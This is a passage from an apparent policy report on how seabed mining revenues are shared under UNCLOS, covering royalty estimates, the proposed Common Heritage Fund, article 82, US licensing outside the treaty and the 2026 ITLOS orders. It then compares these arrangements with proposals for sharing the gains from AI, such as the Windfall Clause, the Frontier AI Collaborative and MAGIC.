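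Bombaka and Tippet assumed that three nodule mines would open in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in 2028 and three more in 2031, each paying the two-stage royalty. For revenue, they tripled the sales that a 2023 paper by Wilde and colleagues had estimated for two mines using the MIT model.

From the royalties they subtracted $13 million a year for the Authority's running costs and a quarter of the total for the fund that assists land-based producers. They took off nothing for the Enterprise, and nothing to repay members for past contributions, an idea that the Finance Committee has raised. They then divided the rest with their reconstruction of Squires's 2025 formula. These are the results in millions of 2018 dollars a year:

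| | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal sales from all mines | 5,550 | 12,600 | 16,050 |
| Royalties to the Authority | 111 | 504 | 963 |
| Left for sharing | 70 | 365 | 709 |
| Brazil | 2.334 | 12.169 | 23.638 |
| Average African state | 0.344 | 1.775 | 3.448 |
| Average Pacific island state | 0.046 | 0.241 | 0.468 |
| Nauru | 0.020 | 0.105 | 0.203 |

Zambia would receive $281,000 a year at first, about 0.001 per cent of its national output, and $2.8 million a year from 2036, or 0.014 per cent. The Marshall Islands would start with $11,000 a year, compared with the $31 million it earns from selling access to its tuna.

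Nauru's sponsorship agreement would bring it about $6 million a year from a single mine of the size in the MIT model. Even in the best period, its common-heritage share of the royalties from six mines would be about $200,000. A small state would therefore gain much more from sponsoring a miner than from its share of everyone's royalties.

Some of Bombaka and Tippet's assumptions probably make their totals too high. They assume that each mine sells almost $2.7 billion of metal a year at full production. The nickel and copper from a mine of that size would sell for a little over $1 billion at early 2026 prices, so the estimate depends heavily on manganese and cobalt. Wilde and colleagues had warned that even two mines could push down the price of manganese, yet Bombaka and Tippet tripled the sales without lowering any price. Their dates also look too early, because the mining regulations are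 still unfinished and a company could hardly have a large mine running under them by 2028.

The figures for individual countries have a separate problem. The annex calculates the weight for unfair income differences by dividing the income that a country's circumstances predict by the world average, so countries whose circumstances favour a high income get a larger weight. This may explain why Brazil receives 3.3 per cent of the money and Nigeria only 2.7 per cent, although Nigeria has more people and is much poorer. The totals are more reliable than the ranking of countries, though the fault may lie in the reconstruction and not in Squires's method.

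The choice of formula makes little difference for some countries. Applying Ghana's 0.66 per cent share from Technical Study 31 to the same $70 million gives about $465,000 a year, compared with Bombaka and Tippet's $440,000. Wilde and colleagues also concluded that the money available for sharing would be tiny, about 0.001 per cent of the members' combined national income, so this finding does not depend on who paid for the brief. The equalisation measure, which Bombaka and Tippet left out, could raise the amounts, but even if it doubled the Authority's revenue, Zambia would receive only about 0.03 per cent of its national output.

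Their comparison with private returns is much weaker. They report that mining companies would keep 98 per cent of revenue in the early years and 94 per cent later, worth $15.1 billion a year. They acknowledge that this is revenue before the companies pay for ships, fuel, processing and interest, and say that public information is not good enough to estimate profits. A mine that barely broke even would also keep 94 per cent of its revenue, so the figure cannot show whether companies would get an unfair share.

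### The Common Heritage Fund

The 1971 UN report had suggested that direct payments to every government might split the early proceeds into amounts too small to matter, and that it could be better to spend them on priority programmes, such as development in the poorest countries. Technical Study 31 revived the idea as a "Seabed Sustainability Fund" for research, training and conservation. The Finance Committee considered a draft proposal for a Common Heritage Fund in July 2023, and draft financial regulations followed in 2024.

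Under those drafts, mining revenue would first pay for the Authority's administration, then for the Enterprise and for assistance to land-based producers. The rest would go to the fund. A management board would choose projects with advice from a scientific committee. In July 2025 the Assembly described the fund as "one of the possible ways" to share revenue and asked the Secretariat to develop the concept. The Assembly did not rule out payments to governments.

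The consultant Charles Cooper set out the resulting design in *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, which proposes two channels for grants. One would pay for national and regional training and research centres. The other would set a maximum allocation for each member, calculated from population, income per head and the vulnerability index. A government would have to submit an acceptable project to receive any of its allocation. The fund would hold back 20 per cent of this second channel's money for projects with exceptional results. It would decide on applications within 120 days and review its rules every five years.

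The fund's legal basis is fairly secure, because article 140 leaves the choice of mechanism to the Authority and covers more than financial benefits. Bombaka and Tippet accept that UNCLOS does not require cash payments, but they object that the fund turns countries with a right to a share into applicants who compete for grants. Governments with scientists and experienced officials would write better proposals than those without. They also worry that the fund would in effect subsidize the mining industry by paying for environmental data and training that the industry needs.

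Cooper addresses both objections. He would bar the fund from paying for work that contractors are responsible for, and would offer governments up to $15,000 each to prepare an application. But some governments' maximum allocations may be too small for this to help them. By Bombaka and Tippet's figures, Tuvalu's share would be about $5,000 a year before 2031, so its government could spend three times as much on applying as it could receive in a year.

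A shared programme makes more sense at that scale. Seventy million dollars a year would pay for far more training places than contractors now offer, and a training centre could serve several small states at once. But governments would lose control over the money, and the drafts do not guarantee any country a minimum. A fund would also leave a board to decide who deserves what, one project at a time.

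### Article 82 and the outer continental shelf

Some of the seabed's oil and gas lies more than 200 nautical miles from shore but still on a country's continental shelf. During the treaty talks, many governments regarded this outer shelf as part of the common heritage. They let coastal states keep the rights to it, and in return article 82 of UNCLOS requires those states to pay the treaty's other members a percentage of what they produce there.

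The coastal state owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it owes 1 per cent of the value or volume of production, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until the twelfth year, then stays at 7 per cent. A field producing $1 billion worth of oil a year would cost its state $10 million in year six, $70 million in year twelve and $280 million over the first twelve years. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral owes nothing.

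The state sends the money through the Authority, which passes it on to the treaty's members. The Finance Committee has studied these payments alongside the mining royalties, since the same formula could divide both, but Technical Study 31 says the money must be kept in separate accounts because the entitlements differ. Only members of UNCLOS can receive article 82 money, whereas mining in the Area must benefit mankind as a whole. Article 82 also gives particular weight to the least developed countries and to landlocked ones, which have no continental shelf.

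Squires and Lodge allowed for this preference by raising η from 1 to 1.1 for low-income landlocked states. This raised the average share of the 20 states in that group from 0.54 to 0.71 per cent. If coastal states paid in $500 million, the 20 would receive an average of $3.6 million each, about $850,000 more than under the ordinary formula.

Governments must also decide how much control the International Seabed Authority has over the money. The Authority describes itself as only a conduit, which suggests that it should pass payments straight on to governments. Cooper disagrees, pointing out that article 82 refers to payments "through the Authority", not to direct payments. He would put the money in a separate part of the Common Heritage Fund. The conduit reading fits the origin of the payments better, because coastal states agreed to compensate other countries, not to finance an international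 programme.

No state has yet paid anything under article 82, and no miner has paid a production royalty for the Area. The best-known project that could trigger article 82 payments is Bay du Nord, an oil project about 500 kilometres off Newfoundland that has not started production. If production begins in the early 2030s, Canada will owe nothing until the second half of that decade.

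## The United States outside the treaty, 1994 to 2026

The United States signed the 1994 Agreement on 29 July 1994, the day after the General Assembly adopted it. The Agreement met most of the objections that Reagan had listed in 1982, but joining the treaty also required the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and the full Senate has never voted on it. In 2025 the US government turned back to the 1980 Act to license American companies to mine the Area without going through the Authority.

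### Three attempts in the Senate

President Clinton sent UNCLOS and the Agreement to the Senate in October 1994. Republicans won control of the Senate a month later. Jesse Helms, who became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the treaty and held no hearings on it. The United States was a provisional member of the Authority until that status expired in November 1998. It now attends as an observer without a vote.

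The committee later approved the treaty twice. In February 2004, under the Republican Richard Lugar, it voted 19 to 0. In October 2007 it voted 17 to 4, and President George W. Bush supported ratification. The Senate's leaders, Republican in 2004 and Democratic in 2007, did not bring the treaty to the floor.

In 2012 John Kerry, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, held hearings at which the secretaries of state and defence and the country's most senior general spoke for the treaty. On 16 July the Republican senators Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte came out against it, bringing the number of declared opponents to 34, just enough to block a treaty when all 100 senators vote. Kerry dropped the attempt without a committee vote.

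Supporters of joining argued mainly that the navy needed its rights of passage fixed in a treaty, because rights that rest on custom can erode as states' practice changes. Membership would also give the United States its reserved seat on the Council and give oil and mining companies an internationally recognised title. Lockheed Martin, a defence company that had acquired two of the American exploration licences of 1984, told the committee in 2012 that multibillion-dollar investments in seabed mining needed the legal rights the treaty provided. Rather than wait for the Senate, the company used a British subsidiary, which from 2013 held an exploration contract from the Authority with Britain as its sponsor. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state when the treaty opened for signature, wrote in 2007 that the 1994 changes had made the seabed rules acceptable.

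Opponents replied that American warships already sailed where they needed to. Many also objected to the treaty's courts and to paying royalties to an international body. They mostly meant the article 82 payments on oil and gas from the outer continental shelf, which the Authority would pass on to other governments. Donald Rumsfeld, who had lobbied allied governments against the treaty for Reagan, raised the objection to royalties at the 2012 hearings.

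The objection was right that the United States would have owed royalties, and the 1994 Agreement could not change that because article 82 is not in Part XI. The fear that the Authority would pass American royalties to hostile governments was less justified, because the Council can adopt a sharing formula only by consensus, and the United States would have had a seat on it.

The concessions of 1994 probably failed because they gave senators few reasons to join. Other navies and coastal states mostly treated the United States as if it had the treaty's rights of passage. In December 2023 the United States even announced the limits of an outer continental shelf of about a million square kilometres without joining. Nobody was mining the deep seabed, so no American company was visibly losing business, and a third of the Senate was enough to block the treaty.

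### Back to the 1980 Act

On 24 April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits under the 1980 Act. The Metals Company's American subsidiary, TMC USA, applied within days for two exploration licences and a mining permit. On 21 January 2026 NOAA combined the licence and permit applications into one procedure, and TMC USA filed under it the next day.

NOAA first checks that an application is complete, then decides whether to certify it, which means accepting that the company has the money and technical ability and that its plans are adequate. An environmental impact statement and another round of public comments follow. Before it issues a permit, NOAA must find that the mining would not unreasonably interfere with other states' freedoms on the high seas or conflict with a treaty in force for the United States, which UNCLOS is not.

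| Company | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Holds two exploration licences from 1984 |
| TMC USA, exploration only | NOAA has certified the application |
| TMC USA, exploration and mining | Decision on certification due by mid-December |
| Deep Sea Minerals Corp. | NOAA found its exploration application in substantial compliance in June |

The certification in the second row was the first under the Act since Trump returned to office. Two conservation groups sued over it on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had not published the material the public needed in order to comment, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The fourth row comes from Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

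Nobody yet holds a permit to mine. The December decision covers only certification, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). NOAA had earlier planned to make that decision by the end of October. The Legal 500 reports that TMC USA expects the whole process to finish by the end of March 2027. That schedule leaves little time for an impact statement. At a conference in Japan, a NOAA official more cautiously promised the first mining permit within twelve months, according to amandavandyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

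### The area claimed

At least seven companies have filed about a dozen applications with NOAA since April 2025, and nine appear to be active. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, by Alberts and Alegría, maps those in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. According to UA.News' summary of their results, *US claims to Pacific Ocean seabed areas could reach 963,000 sq km*, seven applications there cover about 728,000 square kilometres and Lockheed Martin's two licences cover another 235,000. The total, about 963,000 square kilometres, is slightly larger than Tanzania and excludes a further claim of 147,000 square kilometres whose coordinates are not public.

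The Authority's 17 contracts in the zone, signed over 25 years, cover 1.23 million square kilometres. The claims made through the American route in 18 months, together with the old licences, cover almost 80 per cent as much area, or about half as much as the Authority's contracts and reserved areas combined. This comparison overstates the American route's progress, because a claim costs little and NOAA may reject or shrink it.

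Some American claims overlap the Authority's contract areas, some overlap its reserved areas and some overlap each other. Earlier in 2026, the interim head of the Enterprise estimated the overlap with reserved areas at about 80,000 square kilometres. TMC USA's application covers areas that its sister companies NORI and TOML hold under contract from the Authority, and those companies will not object. A developing state that hoped to explore a reserved area might, because it could find an American permit holder already there.

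### Who would share the revenue

No country would have a right to a share under the American route. The 0.75 per cent tax in the 1980 Act stopped applying on 28 June 1990, according to *The Ore Without a Common Court* (Perera, 2026). Trump's order asked several departments to report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible, but nothing obliges a permit holder to pay into one.

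At the royalty rates now under discussion, a mine selling $1 billion of metal a year would owe the Authority $20 million annually at first and $60 million later. The old American tax would have taken $7.5 million. Today the only foreign governments likely to receive anything are Nauru and Tonga, through their private agreements with The Metals Company. Greenpeace International treats the payments promised to Nauru as evidence that NORI supports the American plan.

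### Whether the common heritage rule binds non-members

NOAA spokeswoman Kim Doster told Alberts and Alegría that the United States regards seabed exploration and mining as freedoms of the high seas, which a state may exercise as long as it takes reasonable account of other states' interests. The argument starts from the rule that a treaty binds only the states that join it. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which the United States joined, lists freedoms such as navigation and fishing, but the list is not exhaustive. On this view, a miner may take nodules just as a trawler may take fish, provided that nobody claims the seabed itself.

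Opponents of the American position rely on customary international law, the rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. In 1970 no state opposed the General Assembly's declaration on common heritage, and the United States voted for it. UNCLOS now has 172 members, including all seven governments that joined the United States in the 1984 understanding on licences outside the treaty. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that members at the Authority's summer session unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive mandate over mining in the Area, although only 85 states attended the Assembly. The European Commission also disputes the American position, as does *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. China has a stake in the regime, because its companies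 hold more of the Authority's contracts than any other country's.

The United States can reply to the argument from custom that a state can be exempt from a rule if it objects consistently while the rule is forming. Congress put its view of the seabed into law in 1980. But the American record is not entirely consistent. The United States voted for the 1970 declaration, signed the 1994 Agreement and has never withdrawn its signature. Many lawyers hold that a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

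What customary law requires of the United States depends on how broad the rule is. There is strong evidence for a narrow rule that no state may appropriate the Area, and the United States itself disclaims sovereignty over the seabed in the 1980 Act. A broad rule would require anyone who mines to get the Authority's permission and share the proceeds. That is much harder to establish, because a state that never joined the Authority would need its permission and have to pay it at rates nobody has set. A court could accept the narrow rule, find that exclusive American permits break it, and still not order the United States to share any money.

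No court has decided even the narrow question. In its note *Consideration of a request for an advisory opinion* (2026), the International Seabed Authority acknowledges that no international tribunal has explicitly declared the principle customary law, though it says states have respected the ban on appropriation for more than 30 years.

Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that pollution is separate from the dispute over ownership. Under customary law, he says, a non-member must prevent harm, supervise its miners and assess environmental impacts in advance, whatever the status of the sharing rules. Mining stirs up clouds of sediment that drift beyond the licensed area, so the United States could be responsible for damage in areas where other countries' contractors work. If he is right, the United States avoids the treaty's payments by staying outside it but can still be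 liable for damage.

### The Authority's inquiry and the orders of 18 July 2026

The Authority has no power over TMC USA, but it has contracts with NORI and TOML. In July 2025 the Council asked its technical commission to examine whether any contractors were breaking their obligations through "direct or indirect actions" outside the treaty system. In reply to a first request for information, all 21 contractors said they knew of no such problem. NORI also said the inquiry was unlawful.

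The commission singled out two companies, NORI and TOML, for closer attention. On 16 March 2026 the Secretary-General sent NORI three questions:

- whether it had done, or planned to do, anything that might help someone appropriate part of the Area outside UNCLOS
- whether it had acted, or planned to act, inconsistently with its exclusive rights under its contract
- whether this had included, or would include, sharing data from its exploration with anyone outside the contract

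The last question matters most commercially, because NORI's survey data would be very useful to a sister company applying for the same ground. No public evidence shows that NORI passed on data in breach of its contract. NORI asked the commission to explain the procedure and the legal basis of the questions. The chair answered that she could not take a position between the commission's sessions.

NORI and TOML sued the Authority on 5 June in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. These were the Chamber's first contested cases. Both companies asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry until it gave a final judgment.

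On 18 July the eleven judges unanimously ordered temporary measures, set out in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) and its parallel order for TOML:

1. The Authority must follow the applicable law, including due process, in the inquiry. In NORI's case this also covers its application to extend its contract.
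2. The Authority must explain its procedure and its questions to each company so that the company can answer properly and within a reasonable time.
3. Both sides must cooperate and avoid making the dispute worse.
4. Both sides had to report to the Chamber by 31 August.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) points out that the judges did not suspend the inquiry. They did not decide whether NORI or TOML had broken a contract, whether the American route was lawful, or whether they would ultimately have jurisdiction.

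The Metals Company presented the result as a victory in *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026), which quotes its chief executive, Gerard Barron, as saying that the Chamber had confirmed the companies' protections as legal rights. The judges found only that the companies' right to due process was "plausible", which is the test for temporary measures. UNCLOS bars the Chamber from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion, but the judges held that this bar does not cover due process. If that reasoning survives to the final judgment, the company will have made a lasting gain, because contractors could challenge an inquiry at an early stage.

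The Chamber also noted, less helpfully for the company, that a contractor acquires "no independent legal title" to the resources of the Area and may do only what the treaty, the Authority's rules and its contract allow. On that reasoning, NORI could not give its sister company any right to the nodules. But the passage is background, and the order does not decide the merits.

### The July session

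The Council was already meeting in Kingston when the orders arrived. On 20 July it extended NORI's contract for five years from 22 July, the day the old one expired. Many members stressed that the inquiry was a separate procedure, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). The Authority had promised the judges to keep the two procedures apart, so refusing the extension because of an unfinished inquiry would have invited another lawsuit.

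The following week the Assembly considered asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion. The Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, who had called unilateral mining a violation of international law, proposed asking whether the ban on appropriating the Area is customary law, what members must do to avoid recognising a claim to the seabed, and what they must do about minerals recovered outside Part XI.

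Members had procedural and substantive objections, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) described consensus as "distant". Some members may be hesitating for tactical reasons, since an opinion that the rule is not customary law would badly damage the Authority. The Assembly asked Malta, whose ambassador had started the debate in 1967, to compile members' views.

### Refusing the minerals

Members of UNCLOS have more influence over what happens after the nodules reach the surface. Article 137 bars states, companies and individuals from acquiring or recognising rights in minerals from the Area except under Part XI. A government could rely on this article to ban imports of the metal or to stop smelters on its territory from processing the nodules.

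The Metals Company depends on firms in member states. Allseas, a Swiss-based offshore contractor, developed its collection system, and Pacific Metals, a Japanese smelter, has run its processing trials. The company is looking for processing plants, either existing ones overseas or new ones in the United States. China refined 78 per cent of the world's cobalt in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by PJ Media, so losing access to Chinese refineries would rule out much of the industry.

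Doubts about ownership could also make it harder to raise money, as banks warned GAO in 1982. Stock market investors seem less worried now. Marine Technology News reported that The Metals Company's shares rose 13 per cent on the morning of 9 November, when the company said a NOAA decision was near. But lending to build a mine carries different risks from buying shares in the hope of a permit.

A boycott would have weaknesses. Refiners mix metals from many sources, so governments would need documents tracing each shipment. Japan and the European countries might read article 137 narrowly because they want supplies that do not depend on China. The United States could also build its own plants, at a higher cost. Members do not yet agree on how far the duty goes, which is why Carvalho's third question is about it. No American permit holder has brought up a cargo, so no government has had to decide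 whether to refuse one.

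## Proposals for sharing AI gains, 2020 to 2026

No treaty gives countries a claim to AI gains as UNCLOS does for seabed minerals. There are only proposals, mostly from researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies. Most fit the three types that Dennis and colleagues distinguish: financial proceeds, access to AI systems and development resources. Money gives recipients the most flexibility but does little to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. Development resources could reduce that dependence, but sharing them may also spread dangerous capabilities.

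### Financial proceeds and the Windfall Clause

The best-known plan for sharing money is a promise that companies would make before they had anything to share. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI developers commit themselves to donating part of any extremely large future profits for the benefit of humanity. The amount would depend on the size of a company's profit relative to gross world product, the total output of the world economy:

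| Part of the profit, as a share of gross world product | Share donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The rates work like income tax brackets, as they did in the mixed scheme of 1982. In the proposal's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.4 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion, or a little under 10 per cent of its profit. If world output were $110 trillion, a company with a profit of $200 billion would donate only $900 million.

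O'Keefe and colleagues argued that signing would be cheap because such profits are unlikely. They assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of reaching profits of $5 trillion by 2060 and would then pay $488 billion a year for ever, and they discounted the payments at about 10 per cent a year. On these assumptions, the promise cost $649 million in 2019, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor had given in 2015. The figure is sensitive to the discount rate, and would be about $980 million at exactly 10 per cent over 41 years.

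The low expected cost also matters legally, because American directors must act in their company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues think courts would judge the promise by what directors could expect when they signed it. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

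One objection to the clause is that elected governments should tax windfall profits and decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall, but reply that a company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and that the money could cross borders, unlike most tax revenue. Their answer to evasion is weaker. A company could use accounting or contractual loopholes, or simply break its promise, and they accept that careful drafting would solve only part of the problem. They also leave open who would distribute the money and how, so the clause, like UNCLOS, sets precise payment rates but no formula for dividing the money among recipients.

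No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause, but the idea has influenced later plans. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare et al., 2024) cites it to support the view that governments and companies are more likely to accept and honour redistribution if they commit before the gains exist. The AI treaty it proposes could have a separate protocol on benefit sharing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention a "Windfall Trust" for all living people, and a call by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, for a global fund for AI. Another variant is an "AI Growth Bond", which would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. It would not depend on companies keeping a promise, but someone would first have to pay for the shares.

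### Access to systems and resources for building them

A country may need a working AI system more than a payment. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it to people the market serves badly. Commercial systems may work poorly in local languages, cost too much, or come with restrictions that stop local developers from adapting them.

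The Collaborative would pool money from its members and from development programmes. It would then contract with AI companies for suitable systems, set affordable prices, and pay for training and infrastructure. Ho and colleagues modelled it partly on Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk purchases for poor countries and promises to buy vaccines in advance, giving manufacturers a reason to develop them. Governments might also accept stricter AI regulation or limits on military AI in return for membership.

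Ho and colleagues doubted that the Collaborative would promote development effectively, because poor countries lack much more than access to AI. They also saw a conflict between wide distribution and safety, because a system powerful enough to defend against dangerous AI could itself be dangerous in the wrong hands.

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen lists ways the United States could limit this danger. It could share models built for one purpose, such as healthcare, or general models one to three generations behind the best. It could also filter the models' answers, monitor use, slow the system down, or keep the power to cut off access. Each restriction makes sharing safer for the provider but less valuable to the recipient.

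Some forms of access need no new institution. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, and frontier states could offer export finance. Resource sharing goes further, and Dennis and colleagues include in it subsidised computing power, training programmes, datasets and information about how developers train their models. This could help more countries build AI industries, but it could also take scarce resources from the leading developers and delay scientific advances that would benefit everyone.

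Nobody has set up the Collaborative. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite for an AI body as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and promotes civilian nuclear technology. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in late 2024, did not mention an AI agency. This evidence is only indirect, since governments that reject an inspectorate might still pay for a fund like the Collaborative.

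### A joint international project

Other writers want states to develop advanced AI together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes doing this through a treaty. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most or all cognitive tasks. The consortium would share the benefits equitably among its members, and states otherwise left out of the race could influence how the technology develops. Its staff would come from many countries but would have to pass expertise tests and security checks, so a member without trained researchers might have few of its people on staff.

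*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, describes MAGIC as the world's only advanced AI facility, with a moratorium on systems elsewhere that use more than a set amount of computing power. This is closer to what developing states first wanted for the Enterprise than to the parallel system they accepted. Daniel Dewey, who suggested a similar monopoly over hazardous AI development, admitted that it might be politically intractable. Kemp and others proposed a UN AI Research Organization, which would restrict frontier states less because it would build AI in the public interest without closing other projects.

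The main kinds of proposal have approximate counterparts in the seabed regime:

| What countries would share | AI proposals | Seabed counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Financial proceeds | Windfall Clause, global fund, AI Growth Bond | Miners' royalties and the Authority's duty to share them equitably |
| Access to systems | Frontier AI Collaborative, lower prices in poorer countries | Technology transfer, compulsory in 1982 and cooperative since 1994 |
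| Development resources | Computing power, datasets, training | Technology transfer, contractors' training places |
| A joint project | MAGIC, UN AI Research Organization | The Enterprise |

The seabed precedent fits access to AI least closely. The drafters of the 1982 convention designed technology transfer so that the Enterprise could run its own mine. A country that uses a foreign AI model over the internet gets the model's output, so it is more like a customer buying nickel.

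### Sharing as an entitlement

The proposals also differ in their reasons for sharing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five reasons why everyone is entitled to benefit. First, people have a human right to essentials that may depend on technology. Second, developers who can do great good with relatively little sacrifice ought to do it. Third, it is unfair that place of birth determines so much, when a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Fourth, the rules of the world economy are unjust, and those who benefit from them should help correct this. Fifth, people build knowledge collectively.

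The argument about knowledge is the most specific to technology. AI developers rely on centuries of mathematics and science, and they train their systems on a vast stock of public knowledge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that anyone who profits from this shared knowledge should give something back to the people who sustain it, including those who contribute indirectly today, such as teachers, taxpayers and rare-earth miners.

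The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who passively benefit from a public good generally owe nothing for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies are not passive, because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. It is harder to show that everyone has a claim to the gains, since a young child or a farmer on a remote island may have contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to let everyone benefit. But they concede that a fully universal claim may need the further premise that humankind owns some natural resources in common.

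This premise is close to the common heritage principle, which people had applied to science before Arvid Pardo applied it to the seabed. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of scientific advancement, and the same article protects the interests of authors and inventors. René Cassin, one of the Declaration's drafters, regarded science as part of the common heritage of mankind.

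Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than other people and reject only a claim to exclusive benefit. This makes their position easier to defend, but they do not say how much anyone is owed, and they accept that free services or affordable products may be enough in some cases. A company could therefore agree with them and argue that it already meets its obligation by offering a free chatbot.

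### Sharing as an exchange

A frontier state could also share gains in return for something it wants, without any agreement about what anyone deserves. Maas and Villalobos summarise a bargain proposed by Stafford and Trager, who draw on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and kept access to civilian nuclear technology. In the AI version, a state far behind gives up the race in return for a share of the technology or wealth, much like the offer that Dennis and colleagues consider. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". By the same reasoning, two states that are nearly level have less to gain from such a deal.

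Other writers attach similar offers to safety treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs. Other countries could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as incentives to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a plan in which states would have to restrict trade in AI products with countries that lacked safety certification, so a country might join mainly to avoid losing its suppliers.

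Justen considers what the American government could achieve by sharing AI gains. It might persuade other states to join a coalition on safe AI, or secure its lead enough for American developers to slow down and work on safety. He distinguishes benefit sharing, which does not greatly change the balance of power, from power sharing, which does. Money and monitored access to a model usually count as benefits. Giving another state a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), offensive military technology or a veto over major decisions would be power sharing. Justen admits that the distinction is blurry, since a very large and irrevocable payment also makes the recipient stronger.

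The distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power matters most for rivals. China would have little reason to stop developing its most advanced AI in return for benefits that the United States could later withdraw. Justen therefore thinks power sharing should be an option, although it would be much harder to offer.

Even a generous offer might not be credible. Justen suggests international oversight, money held by a third party, and small reversible steps, so that China might pause its programme without dismantling it. But a state with sufficiently advanced AI might be able to break any agreement with little consequence. If other governments expected this, they might refuse a deal that would otherwise suit them, and Justen offers no solution. A provider can switch off access to a model at any time but cannot easily recover money it has paid, so sharing access is safer for the provider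 but harder for the recipient to trust.

Paying states to hold back could also encourage them to start AI programmes in order to be paid for holding back. Sharing technology can be dangerous too. Justen cites Atoms for Peace, the American programme to share civilian nuclear technology, which may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons.

If AI gains were shared as an entitlement, the poorest people would have the strongest claims, whatever their governments could offer. A bargain would instead favour states with something the leading AI state wants, such as a rival AI programme or, in Taiwan's case, a vital part of the chip industry. A poor country with neither would have little to trade except its agreement to the rules. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) fear that strategic sharing will leave poorer countries choosing between dependence on the United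 States and dependence on China. They suggest that India, a huge market for AI companies, might have enough leverage to demand both access to advanced systems and the means to develop its own.

### Whether markets already spread the gains

Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that none of these arrangements would be needed if ordinary trade spread the gains widely enough. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models has fallen rapidly. Companies also have a commercial reason to find more customers.

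Cass-Beggs and colleagues reply that markets will fall short in three ways. Some people cannot use AI because they lack basic infrastructure. In 2023 about 37 per cent of people in Africa used the internet, compared with up to 91 per cent in Europe. Companies have too little incentive to use AI for goods that benefit everyone, such as some vaccines and green technologies. Lower prices would spread some of the gains, but much of the income could go to the few organisations that control the most productive systems.

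The objection is strongest against subsidised access to general-purpose systems, because companies already want to sell these widely. It is weaker where people have no internet connection or where a government wants to build its own industry. A cheap chatbot also gives its user's country none of the developer's profits. But if competition keeps prices low, those profits may never be large enough to trigger the Windfall Clause, and users would already receive much of the gain.

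### The seabed case in AI writing

AI researchers have made little use of the seabed regime. Maas and Villalobos list precedents for seven kinds of institution, including one that distributes benefits or access. For that kind, their usual examples are Gavi, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, and they also suggest neglected ones, such as the information-sharing body of the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on genetic resources. Neither list includes the International Seabed Authority.

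UNCLOS appears elsewhere in their review, once as a model for coordinating policy and once because of its tribunal. The first reference is to Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official. In *Paul Nemitz speech at the AI International Accord Roundtable*, he recommends the treaty, praising it as a binding agreement with broad membership and a working court, which governments wrote for a largely unexplored space. He mentions deep-sea mining as an activity that needed common rules, but he does not base his case on how the treaty shares revenue or technology. He also wants as many countries as possible to join the proposed AI accord, though the United States, now a frontier state, has never joined UNCLOS.

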